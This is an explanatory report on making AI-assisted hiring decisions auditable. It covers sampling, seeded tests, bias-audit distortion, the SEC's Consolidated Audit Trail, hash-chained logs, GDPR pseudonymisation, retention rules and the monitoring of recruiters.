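An auditor can test whole chains by choosing decisions at random and trying to reconstruct each one. Suppose that the auditor chooses 59 and all of them reconstruct. If 5% of all decisions were broken, the chance of finding none in the sample would be:

0.95<sup>59</sup> = 0.048, or 4.8%

If none of 59 sampled decisions fails, the auditor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of all decisions fail, because a sample without failures would be unlikely at a higher failure rate. If one of the 59 fails, that limit rises to about 8%. To lower the limit to 1%, the auditor would need 299 decisions without a failure.

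The calculation is valid only if the auditor counts every decision in the sample and doesn't replace difficult cases with easier ones. Even a proper sample can miss a serious local fault. If one vendor handles 2% of the decisions and loses the identifier every time, a sample of 59 has about a 30% chance of including none of its cases. An employer with several vendors should sample each vendor's decisions separately.

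### Seeded tests

In a seeded test, the employer sends invented applications through the normal workflow and records what happens to each. An auditor then tries to reconstruct the decisions, starting with only the application numbers. Because the testers know what happened, they can detect false links and unlogged events that an ordinary sample might not reveal.

The test should include cases likely to break the links between records, such as two applicants with the same name, a corrected CV that the tool rescores, a connection that fails during scoring, and a rejection that a recruiter later reverses.

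Seeded tests cover only the routes that someone thought to test. They would miss a recruiter who pastes real CVs into a personal chatbot account, or a fault that appears only when thousands of people apply at once. Recruiters may also handle an application more carefully if they recognise it as a test. Because the employer chose the test cases for their difficulty, the success rate on them doesn't estimate the rate for real decisions.

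An invented applicant in a real vacancy could push a real person down the ranking, but a separate test vacancy may have different settings from the real ones. One compromise is to run the test in a separate vacancy with settings copied exactly from a real one. The employer should label the test records afterwards and exclude them from its hiring statistics.

### Detecting gaps from questionnaires

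Compliance staff often ask teams to describe their logs instead of testing the logs themselves. *ComplianceAtlas* automates the review of the teams' answers, applying fixed rules first and using a language model for ambiguous answers. Two of its 20 gap types concern links. L-G2 covers missing mandatory fields or broken links to inputs and outputs, and L-G5 covers the lack of a usable link to the system's version. The mandatory fields do not include a case identifier, so a log could pass both checks without showing which applicant a score belonged to.

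The developers tested the software on 41 questionnaire items about nine AI systems, in which two experts had identified 37 gaps of all types. The software found 32 of the 37 gaps (86.5%) and raised eight false alarms, so 80% of the gaps it reported were real. Its F1 score, which combines the two percentages, was 0.831, compared with 0.533 for the best alternative, a language model given a few examples.

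These results provide very little evidence about links, because the test set contained one L-G2 gap and no L-G5 gaps, and the paper gives no separate score for either. A questionnaire also can't reveal faults that respondents don't know about. A team that believes its tool stores every application number will say so, even if the tool drops one in ten.

### Why unlinked cases can distort a bias audit

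If a fault removes identifiers at random, a bias audit has fewer cases to work with but should still be roughly right. The audit can be badly wrong if the same fault also affects the scores.

Suppose an employer wants to know whether its ranking tool recommends older applicants less often. The recommendations are in the tool's log and the ages are in the applicant tracking system, so the audit can include only linked applications. A separate component reads scanned CVs, but it drops the application number and misreads many qualifications, which lowers those applicants' scores. All 40 applicants who sent scanned CVs are aged 40 or over.

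| | Under 40 | 40 and over |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 100 | 100 |
| Recommended for interview | 50 (50%) | 30 (30%) |
| Linked applicants | 100 | 60 |
| Recommended among linked applicants | 50 (50%) | 27 (45%) |

Bias audits often compare groups by dividing one group's rate by the other's. Among linked applicants, the ratio is 45/50, or 0.90. Among all applicants, it is 30/50, or 0.60. A common US rule of thumb treats a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, so an audit of only the linked applicants would miss the problem.

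The employer could not calculate 0.60 from its linked records, but it could work out how wrong 0.90 might be. The tool might have recommended none of the 40 unlinked applicants or all of them, so the true ratio lies between 0.54 and 1.34. That range is too wide for the audit to settle the question. The employer can also compare linked and unlinked applicants using data in the applicant tracking system, such as age and outcome. Here, it would see that every unlinked applicant was 40 or over.

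### The crash of 6 May 2010

US securities regulators have built a system that links records and measures failures on a far larger scale than any employer would need. The need for it became obvious on 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the futures regulator took almost five months to publish their joint findings.

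Before the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), regulators had no single record of orders across the markets. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes the sources they used instead. One system supplied data on completed trades but not on orders that traders changed or cancelled. Another recorded orders but did not cover all exchange-listed shares until 2011. Options had a separate audit trail, and exchanges kept their own records.

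Combining these sources was slow and prone to error. Regulators had to convert them into one format and then match records using "key fields", values that two sources share. When sources had no key fields, or the fields were not specific enough to identify a single order, investigators had to link records by hand. An auditor with separate hiring logs faces the same problem.

The SEC proposed the CAT 20 days after the 2010 crash and adopted the rule requiring it in 2012. The exchanges did not report that it was fully in place until July 2024. It covers shares and options but not futures, so it would still give investigators only part of the record of a similar crash. According to the official findings, a large futures order played a central role in the 2010 crash.

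### How the CAT links orders

The CAT uses what the SEC calls a "daisy chain approach". Suppose one broker passes a customer's order to a second broker, which sends it to an exchange. The first broker reports that it sent the order as route 501. The second reports that it received route 501, gave the order its own number and sent it on as route 733. The exchange reports that it received route 733. The CAT's operator matches the two reports of each route and gives all the events the same identifier, the CAT-Order-ID.

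Firms can therefore keep their own numbering, provided that the sender and the receiver report the same value for each transfer. In the hiring example, by contrast, the work keeps the same identifier, A-17, from the start. Reporting from both sides also makes failures easier to count, because a route that only one firm reported is easy to spot.

Linking takes time. Firms report by 8 a.m. on the day after the trade and have until 8 a.m. on the third day to correct errors. Regulators get the corrected and linked data by 8 a.m. on the sixth day.

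The CAT NMS Plan's *Industry Member Transaction Compliance Report Card Glossary* defines the unlinked rate within a firm as the number of unlinked records divided by the number eligible for linking. It has a separate measure for routes between firms, and it defines the repaired rate as the share of unlinked records that firms later repair. An employer could calculate the same rates for its own systems and its vendors. If 30 of 1,000 eligible records failed to link and staff repaired 24 of them, the unlinked rate would be 3% and the repaired rate 80%, and 0.6% of eligible records would remain unlinked.

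### Published error rates

The CAT's public figures combine linkage errors with other reporting errors, such as late records. CAT NMS Plan's *Monthly CAT Update Newsletter* (2026) put the July error rate at 0.0904% for shares and 0.0528% for options. The July newsletter gave higher rates for June, 0.1789% for shares and 0.2010% for options, and the April newsletter gave a March rate of 0.4606% for shares. The newsletters with the June and July figures give no separate rate for linkage. An executive at the CAT's operator told FTF News that brokers' error rates started high and fell below 3% as they prepared for the October 2020 deadline, the first for linking orders between firms.

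These are rates per record, and one order can produce many records. If each order had 20 records, and each record had an independent 0.0904% chance of an error, about 1.8% of orders would have at least one error. The real share could be lower, because errors often cluster in the same orders.

Cut-off dates can also hide errors. In an example from CAT NMS Plan's *CAT Report Card TradeDt vs ProcessDt* (2023), on 13 March a firm submitted 40 records from 23 February. It had missed the cut-off for February's report card, and the records appeared in neither February's figures nor March's. An employer should group its results by decision date and recalculate them when late records arrive.

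### Disputes over cost and privacy

In 2016 the SEC expected the CAT to cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The exchanges' original budget for 2025 was more than $248 million, although savings have reduced the 2026 budget to about $156 million. One reason for the high cost is volume. The CAT handled 154 trillion events in 2024, compared with the roughly 14.6 trillion records a year anticipated in the original plan. According to the Federal Register (2025), cloud computing cost $135 million in 2024, or about 88 cents per million events.

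Some ways of saving money would make linking less reliable. The exchanges considered cutting the time for processing links from four days to two, which would have saved an estimated $6 million to $8 million a year. Brokers objected that they would have less time to correct their records, and the exchanges left the idea out of their formal proposal.

Brokers and exchanges have also fought over who should pay. A federal appeals court threw out the funding arrangement in July 2025. The SEC approved a new one in March 2026, and opponents challenged it in court the same month.

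The privacy dispute is about whether regulators should be able to follow one person's trades across brokers. The original plan called for the CAT to collect Social Security numbers, names, addresses and dates of birth. The SEC dropped these requirements in stages between 2020 and January 2026. The database still assigns each customer an identifier, generated from a coded version of the person's tax number, but regulators must ask the broker for the customer's identity. A foreign customer who uses different government documents with different brokers may receive several identifiers, which can leave their records unlinked.

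Some brokers want to abolish the customer identifier, while the New York Stock Exchange has told the SEC that its exchanges need it for their regulatory work. In July 2026 the American Securities Association, which represents brokers and financial advisers, pressed the SEC to remove personal data faster after an internal watchdog reported on leaked case files, according to InvestmentNews' *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls* (2026). The CAT stopped processing names, addresses and years of birth that month, and is due to reject any that firms submit from 7 December 2026.

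On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed rescinding Rule 613, its 2012 rule on the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), according to Newsroom America's *SEC Proposes Rescinding Rule 613 to Restructure Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). The SEC would take over the CAT from 29 exchanges and associations and pay for it with money from Congress. SIFMA, a securities industry trade group, supports the change, according to Traders Magazine's *SIFMA Statement on SEC Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026). Firms would still report substantially the same trading data, and the public can comment until 25 January 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026).

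## Protecting the linked record and the people in it

Some brokers want to abolish the CAT's customer identifier because it lets regulators follow one person everywhere. An employer that links its hiring records faces a similar objection from applicants and from the recruiters whose reviews it logs. The employer also has to show that nobody has altered the records since the decision.

### How a hash chain works

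A hash is a fixed-length code calculated from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, and a small change gives a different one. In a hash chain, software calculates each entry's hash from the entry's content and the previous entry's hash.

In a toy example, a rule computes each entry's hash by multiplying the previous hash by 7, adding the number in the new entry, and keeping the last three digits. The first entry uses 0 as the previous hash.

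| Entry for A-17 | Calculation | Hash | Hash if the score were 66 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Score: 58 | 0 × 7 + 58 | 058 | 066 |
| 2. Length of review: 6 seconds | 58 × 7 + 6 | 412 | 468 |
| 3. Status code: 2 ("rejected") | 412 × 7 + 2 = 2,886 | 886 | 278 |

An auditor checks the log by repeating the calculations. If someone changes the score to 66 and nothing else, the auditor gets 066 for the first entry but finds 058 in the log. If the person also replaces 058 with 066, the second entry's hash no longer matches, because 412 was calculated from 058. To hide the change, the person has to rewrite every later hash as well.

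The toy rule is easy to cheat. Changing the review time to 950 seconds would bring the second hash back to 412 and hide the change to the score. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody has published a practical way to find such a substitute.

### What a chain misses

A chain, like event numbering, cannot reveal an event that the software never recorded. If the review screen crashes before logging the review, the log goes straight from the score to the rejection. The second hash is then 58 × 7 + 2 = 408, and the two-entry chain passes every check. A chain also protects an entry whether or not it is true.

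Deleting only the newest entries also leaves a valid chain. Without the third entry, hashes 058 and 412 still fit together. Replaying the chain alone would miss this deletion, although Ojewale and colleagues write that an auditor can use a replay to confirm that nobody has truncated the log. To detect the deletion, the auditor also needs the final hash or the number of entries from another source.

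Anchoring provides that source by having the employer regularly send its latest hash to someone outside its control, such as a timestamping service. If the employer sends 886 at 18:00 and an administrator later rewrites the whole chain around a score of 66, the new chain ends in 278 and the auditor sees the mismatch. This check would not detect changes made before 18:00.

An anchor shows that something changed but not what. A second copy of the log lets the auditor compare the entries and find the original score. A different administrator has to control the copy, and it doubles the amount of personal data the employer must protect.

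When several companies keep logs, each chain protects only one log, so the table that links their identifiers needs its own protection. If someone replaced run number 8841 with another in the row for A-17, all the logs would still pass their checks, but the auditor would attach another applicant's score to A-17.

### AuditWeave's evidence log

*AuditWeave* is a small Python library that puts the steps of an AI-assisted decision into one hash chain. It has six types of event:

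| Type | Meaning | Possible example for A-17 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A raw document or dataset | The CV |
| Retrieval | Selecting material to answer a query | Finding the parts of the CV about licences |
| Transformation | Processing data | Converting dates of employment into years of experience |
| Inference | A model producing an output | The score of 58 |
| Decision | A conclusion or classification | The rejection |
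| Attestation | A person reviewing and signing off an earlier event | The recruiter confirming the rejection |

None of the types is specifically for disagreement, but an employer could record an override as a decision that lists the recruiter as its actor and links to the score.

The software starts at the rejection, follows the links back through earlier events, and lists the evidence in reading order with the result of the integrity check. Events can also have labels, and an employer could use one to record the application identifier.

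If a document is confidential, an event can store its SHA-256 hash instead. If the applicant later produces a CV, the auditor can hash it and check whether it is the file that the tool received. The hash depends on the file's exact bytes, so saving the same CV again in another program could change it. The auditor also cannot use the hash to recover a CV that the employer has deleted.

The developer tested speed and the detection of changes:

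| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Recording one event, in a run of 10,000 | 22.42 microseconds, against 0.24 for a plain list |
| Checking a chain of 100,000 events | 1.21 seconds |
| Tracing the last event back through all 100,000 | 0.11 seconds |
| Detecting edits, reorderings, deletions and insertions | 2,000 of 2,000 trials |

Recording an event takes 93 times as long as adding it to a plain list, but recording five events for each of 40 applicants would still add less than five milliseconds in total.

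The perfect detection rate confirms that the code works as designed, and the paper acknowledges that this rate follows from how hash chains work. The trials did not include an administrator recalculating the whole chain, and the paper leaves anchoring to future work. It also lists digital signatures for individual reviewers as a planned extension. Without them, the chain can show that nobody changed the reviewer's name afterwards, but not that the reviewer wrote the entry.

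### Why a random identifier is still personal data

Linked records are also easier to misuse. Suppose a manager is curious about a rejected applicant who now works for a competitor. The manager could use A-17 to fetch the CV, the score, the recruiter's reason and any complaint in one query instead of searching several systems.

Replacing the applicant's name with a random value reduces this risk. Under the GDPR, this is pseudonymisation if nobody can attribute the data to a person without additional information, and the organisation keeps that information separate and protected. For A-17, that information is the applicant tracking system entry that links the number to a name.

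In *Pseudonymisation when and how to apply it* (2025), a summary of its draft guidelines, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) considers pseudonymised data to be personal data, even if another party keeps the additional information needed to identify people. Pseudonymisation can make it easier to rely on legitimate interests as the legal basis for using the data (EDPB, 2025), but the employer still has to meet the GDPR's other requirements.

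In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice complicated this position in *EDPS v SRB*, which made it clearer that the same data can be personal for one organisation and anonymous for another. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft from July, work through the consequences. Applied to the hiring case, they suggest these answers:

| Who holds A-17 and the score | Personal data? | Reason |
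|---|---|---|
| The employer | Yes | It can look up the name |
| A vendor scoring applicants on the employer's behalf | Yes | The employer's ability to identify people counts for both |
| An independent research institute | It depends | The institute's own means of identifying people count |

The institute's means of re-identifying people include help it could readily buy, such as a specialist's services. A contract that forbids this would carry some weight, but the draft does not treat it as equivalent to a legal ban. The answer matters because outside research can uncover discrimination. Stanford researchers examined more than four million applications to 150 employers and found racial disparities in one hiring platform's recommendations, according to PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026).

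A company can also identify people without learning their names. The draft defines identifying someone as distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently, and it lists both names and reference codes as direct identifiers. In one of its examples, an advertising company recognises people across several websites by pseudonyms alone. A hiring vendor that gave an applicant the same code at every employer could also recognise that applicant each time, and a rejection by one employer could affect the applicant's chances at the next.

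The guidance may change. The EDPB took comments on the anonymisation draft until 30 October 2026. In February it was still working on the pseudonymisation guidelines, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes report on stakeholder event on anonymisation and pseudonymisation*. EU governments are also negotiating a change to the GDPR. The European Commission proposed in November 2025 that information should not count as personal data for an organisation that cannot reasonably identify the person, according to Rzeczpospolita's *UE chce zmiany RODO. Po pseudonimizacji nie będzie ochrony* (2026).

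### Separate identifiers and a guarded table

An employer can give each outside company a different identifier for the same application. The employer would use A-17 internally and send the vendor a random value such as V-902. Only a mapping table would connect the two. If someone stole the vendor's log, V-902 would not match anything in the employer's systems. ICTRecht's *Pseudonymisation* explains that this limits the damage from a breach at the vendor, provided the mapping table has not leaked too. A stolen log that also contained CVs would still reveal the applicants' names.

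The mapping table then becomes the most sensitive part of the system, and losing it would make it impossible to link any score back to its record. Mondaq's *EDPB release pseudonymization guidelines to enhance GDPR compliance* lists protective measures from the guidelines, including separate storage, restricted access and random generation of pseudonyms.

Much audit work doesn't need the table. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company with a medical advice app checks the quality of the advice using pseudonymised data. If a patient needs a warning, the checkers send the pseudonym and the message to another team, which can identify the patient. An auditor could similarly use pseudonyms to compare scores with outcomes, and ask the recruitment team to contact an applicant only after finding a mistake.

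### Who may run the join

Access rules should apply to the joined record as well as to each log, because someone with harmless access to two logs may learn much more by combining them. One possible division is:

| Role | Can open | Cannot open |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | Applications for their own vacancies | Other vacancies |
| Vendor's engineer | Model versions, errors and running times | Names and CVs |
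| Auditor | All records of the cases under review, until the audit ends | Other cases |
| Keeper of the mapping table | Pairs of identifiers | Scores and reviews |

*An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for financial security teams that shows how software could enforce such rules. The system attaches a "Security Context" to every request, listing the user's role, the data and tools the user may access, and an expiry time. Every component checks this context and refuses the request if it is missing. Components can narrow the permissions they pass on but never broaden them, so an AI agent working for a recruiter could not open anything that the recruiter could not. The system logs each refusal with the rule that the request broke.

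Where feasible, the design also stores references to sensitive evidence instead of copies. In hiring, the audit log could point to the CV in the applicant tracking system, which would check permissions again when someone opened the CV. Fatouros and colleagues propose a plan for evaluating the design but do not claim to have validated it in production.

Auditors need supervision too. Ojewale and colleagues suggest logging each export of evidence as a further event, to record who inspected what and when. For A-17, the entry could name the auditor and give the complaint number that justified the search. Someone other than the auditors should review this log and question any search that lacks a complaint number or returns every applicant over 50. Access to the log should be limited because it reveals who has complained.

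### When one log expires before the others

Deleting a record on schedule can break a link as thoroughly as losing the identifier. The rules on how long to keep hiring records differ widely:

| Rule | What it covers | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 19 and 26(6) | Automatically generated logs of high-risk systems | Six months |
| US federal rule, 29 CFR 1602.14 | Applications and other hiring records that an employer has made or kept | One year |
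| California Code of Regulations, title 2, section 11013 | Hiring records, including data from automated-decision systems | Four years |

Both US periods run from the creation of the record or from the decision, whichever is later. California's rule, part of its employment discrimination regulations, has expressly covered automated-decision data since October 2025. That data includes whatever a tool uses or produces, so a score would be covered. The federal rule is less clear about a log that only the vendor has ever held, because the employer may not have "made or kept" it.

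The AI Act also requires the retention period to suit the system's purpose, but other laws, particularly on data protection, can override these rules. A vendor that wants to store as little as possible may still use six months as its default.

Suppose that a California employer uses such a vendor and rejects A-17 on 1 March 2028:

| Date | What happens | Can an auditor still find the score in the vendor's log? |
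|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2028 | The employer rejects A-17 | Yes |
| 1 September 2028 | The vendor deletes run 8841 | No |
| 1 December 2028 | The applicant files a federal discrimination charge | No |
| 26 December 2028 | The 300-day limit for a federal charge ends | No |
| 1 March 2031 | The three-year limit for a complaint to the state ends | No |
| 1 March 2032 | California's four-year retention period ends | No |

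The applicant files a charge in time, and the employer still has the rejection and the review. But the review refers to output 8841, which no longer exists because the vendor's log is gone. Once the charge is filed, the employer must preserve the relevant records that remain until the case ends.

Keeping records for six months may be enough in Germany, where a rejected applicant usually has two months to claim compensation for discrimination and then three months to sue. In *Mobley v. Workday*, however, the parties were still arguing in November 2026 about applications going back to September 2020, so even a four-year retention period could leave gaps.

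The employer can use its contract with the vendor to set one retention period for all the linked records, based on the longest rule that applies. If the employer's own audit log also holds the score, the cut-off and the model version, the vendor could delete the CV text and the prompt sooner, but an auditor could then no longer check what the model had received.

### Deletion requests and legal holds

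Applicants may want their records deleted sooner. Article 17 of the GDPR gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances, for example when the organisation no longer needs it. The right does not apply where the organisation needs the data to comply with a legal obligation under EU or national law, or to establish, exercise or defend legal claims. California's privacy law gives applicants a similar right at many larger companies, except for records the employer is legally required to keep.

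A legal hold, which suspends normal deletion because of a dispute, can affect people who have no part in the dispute. Under the federal rule, the records relevant to a charge can include the application forms of all the other candidates for the same job. If A-17 files a charge, the employer may have to refuse a deletion request from A-22, who applied for the same vacancy.

An employer can reconcile the two by working through each request in order:

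1. Find every record of the application, including those that vendors hold.
2. Check whether a hold or a legal retention period covers any of them.
3. Delete the rest, and restrict access to the records it must keep.
4. Tell the applicant what it has kept and why.
5. Delete the remaining records when the hold and the retention period end.

The shared identifier helps an employer preserve and delete the records of a single case. Without it, the employer may have to freeze a vendor's whole log to preserve one case. A score that isn't linked to its application can also remain after a deletion request, because nobody can find it by searching for the application. If the score's log entry includes the CV text, the applicant's personal data stays in the log after the employer has confirmed its deletion.

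Deleting an entry from a hash chain breaks the chain. Blockchains have the same problem. The EDPB adopted final guidelines on blockchains in July 2026, according to *EDPB sheds light on anonymisation and web scraping for generative AI* (2026), a notice from Malta's data protection authority, the IDPC. Parts of the guidelines do not cover a blockchain that a single organisation runs for itself, but the EDPB notes that the protective measures could be useful for any blockchain with personal data.

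One such measure is to keep the personal data outside the chain and store only a keyed hash in it, made by combining the data with a secret random key before hashing. If the hash were made without a key, anyone could find a score from 0 to 100 by hashing all 101 possible values. When the data is due for deletion, the employer deletes both the data and the key, and the chain still passes its checks because the hash has not changed. PPC Land's *EDPB forces blockchain firms to avoid storing personal data on chain* reports that the guidelines still treat the hash as personal data. If the chain also contains A-17 in plain text, the employer has to deal with that separately.

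Corrections are simpler. A new entry can correct an earlier one without altering it, according to the National Law Review's summary of the 2025 draft. An auditor can see both the mistaken score and its replacement.

### Monitoring the recruiters

A log detailed enough to show whether a recruiter reviewed A-17 also shows how fast that recruiter works, how often they disagree with the tool and when they take a break. The EDPB's anonymisation draft describes a similar case, in which a company collects the locations of its taxis to plan better routes. The same data lets the company monitor the drivers' performance and see their breaks, so it relates to the drivers too. By the same reasoning, an oversight event is personal data about both the applicant and the recruiter.

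Recruiters have grounds to object, and some might avoid difficult vacancies that would slow them down. Ojewale and colleagues warn that having logs should not legitimise surveillance of workers. Dropping the reviewer's identity and the times would protect recruiters, but it would also remove the evidence that a person with enough time and authority made the decision. The employer would do better to keep both and restrict how it uses the data.

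Hou and colleagues propose safeguards for software developers whose AI sessions an employer records. They would make collection opt-in, let developers withdraw, limit how long the employer keeps raw transcripts, and prohibit using the measures to rank individuals. Managers would see only figures for groups of at least a minimum size, separate from the feedback that developers receive.

Most of these ideas would work in hiring, but opt-in collection would not. If a recruiter could switch off the log, applicants would lose evidence about the decisions that most need checking. Consent is also a weak legal basis under the GDPR when an employer asks for it, because employees may not feel free to refuse.

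Even with a minimum group size, overlapping groups can reveal one person's average. Suppose six recruiters each complete the same number of reviews, and the employer publishes average review times only for groups of five or more. The average is 20 seconds for all six and 23 seconds for the five other than Recruiter 12. Anyone can then calculate that Recruiter 12's average is 6 × 20 − 5 × 23 = 5 seconds. The employer has to prevent overlapping groups like these as well as small ones.

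An auditor investigating A-17 has to open Recruiter 12's review, so the employer should not ban all access to individual recruiters' records. It could allow access for complaints and random audits but not for routine performance management. If an audit finds hundreds of six-second rejections, the employer should check the workload and training before blaming the recruiter.

Several laws limit such monitoring. In the EU, the GDPR requires the employer to have a legal basis, tell recruiters what it records and collect no more than it needs. Systematic monitoring of staff may also require a formal risk assessment beforehand. In *Bărbulescu v. Romania* (2017), a case about an employer that read a worker's messages, the European Court of Human Rights asked whether the worker had received advance notice, how far the monitoring went, and whether a less intrusive method would have been enough.

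In Germany, a works council, which represents employees, has a say when an employer introduces technology that can monitor their behaviour or performance. A review log with names and times would normally count as such technology. If the employer uses AI to evaluate recruiters from the log, that software may itself be a high-risk system under the AI Act, in which case the employer would have to inform the recruiters and their representatives before using it.

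The United States has no general federal law on workplace monitoring. New York requires private employers to give new employees written notice if they monitor email, phone or internet use, but it does not limit how employers use the results. Recruiters there would depend largely on their employer's own rules for protection, so the employer should write down who may see individual review times, and for what purpose, before it starts recording them.
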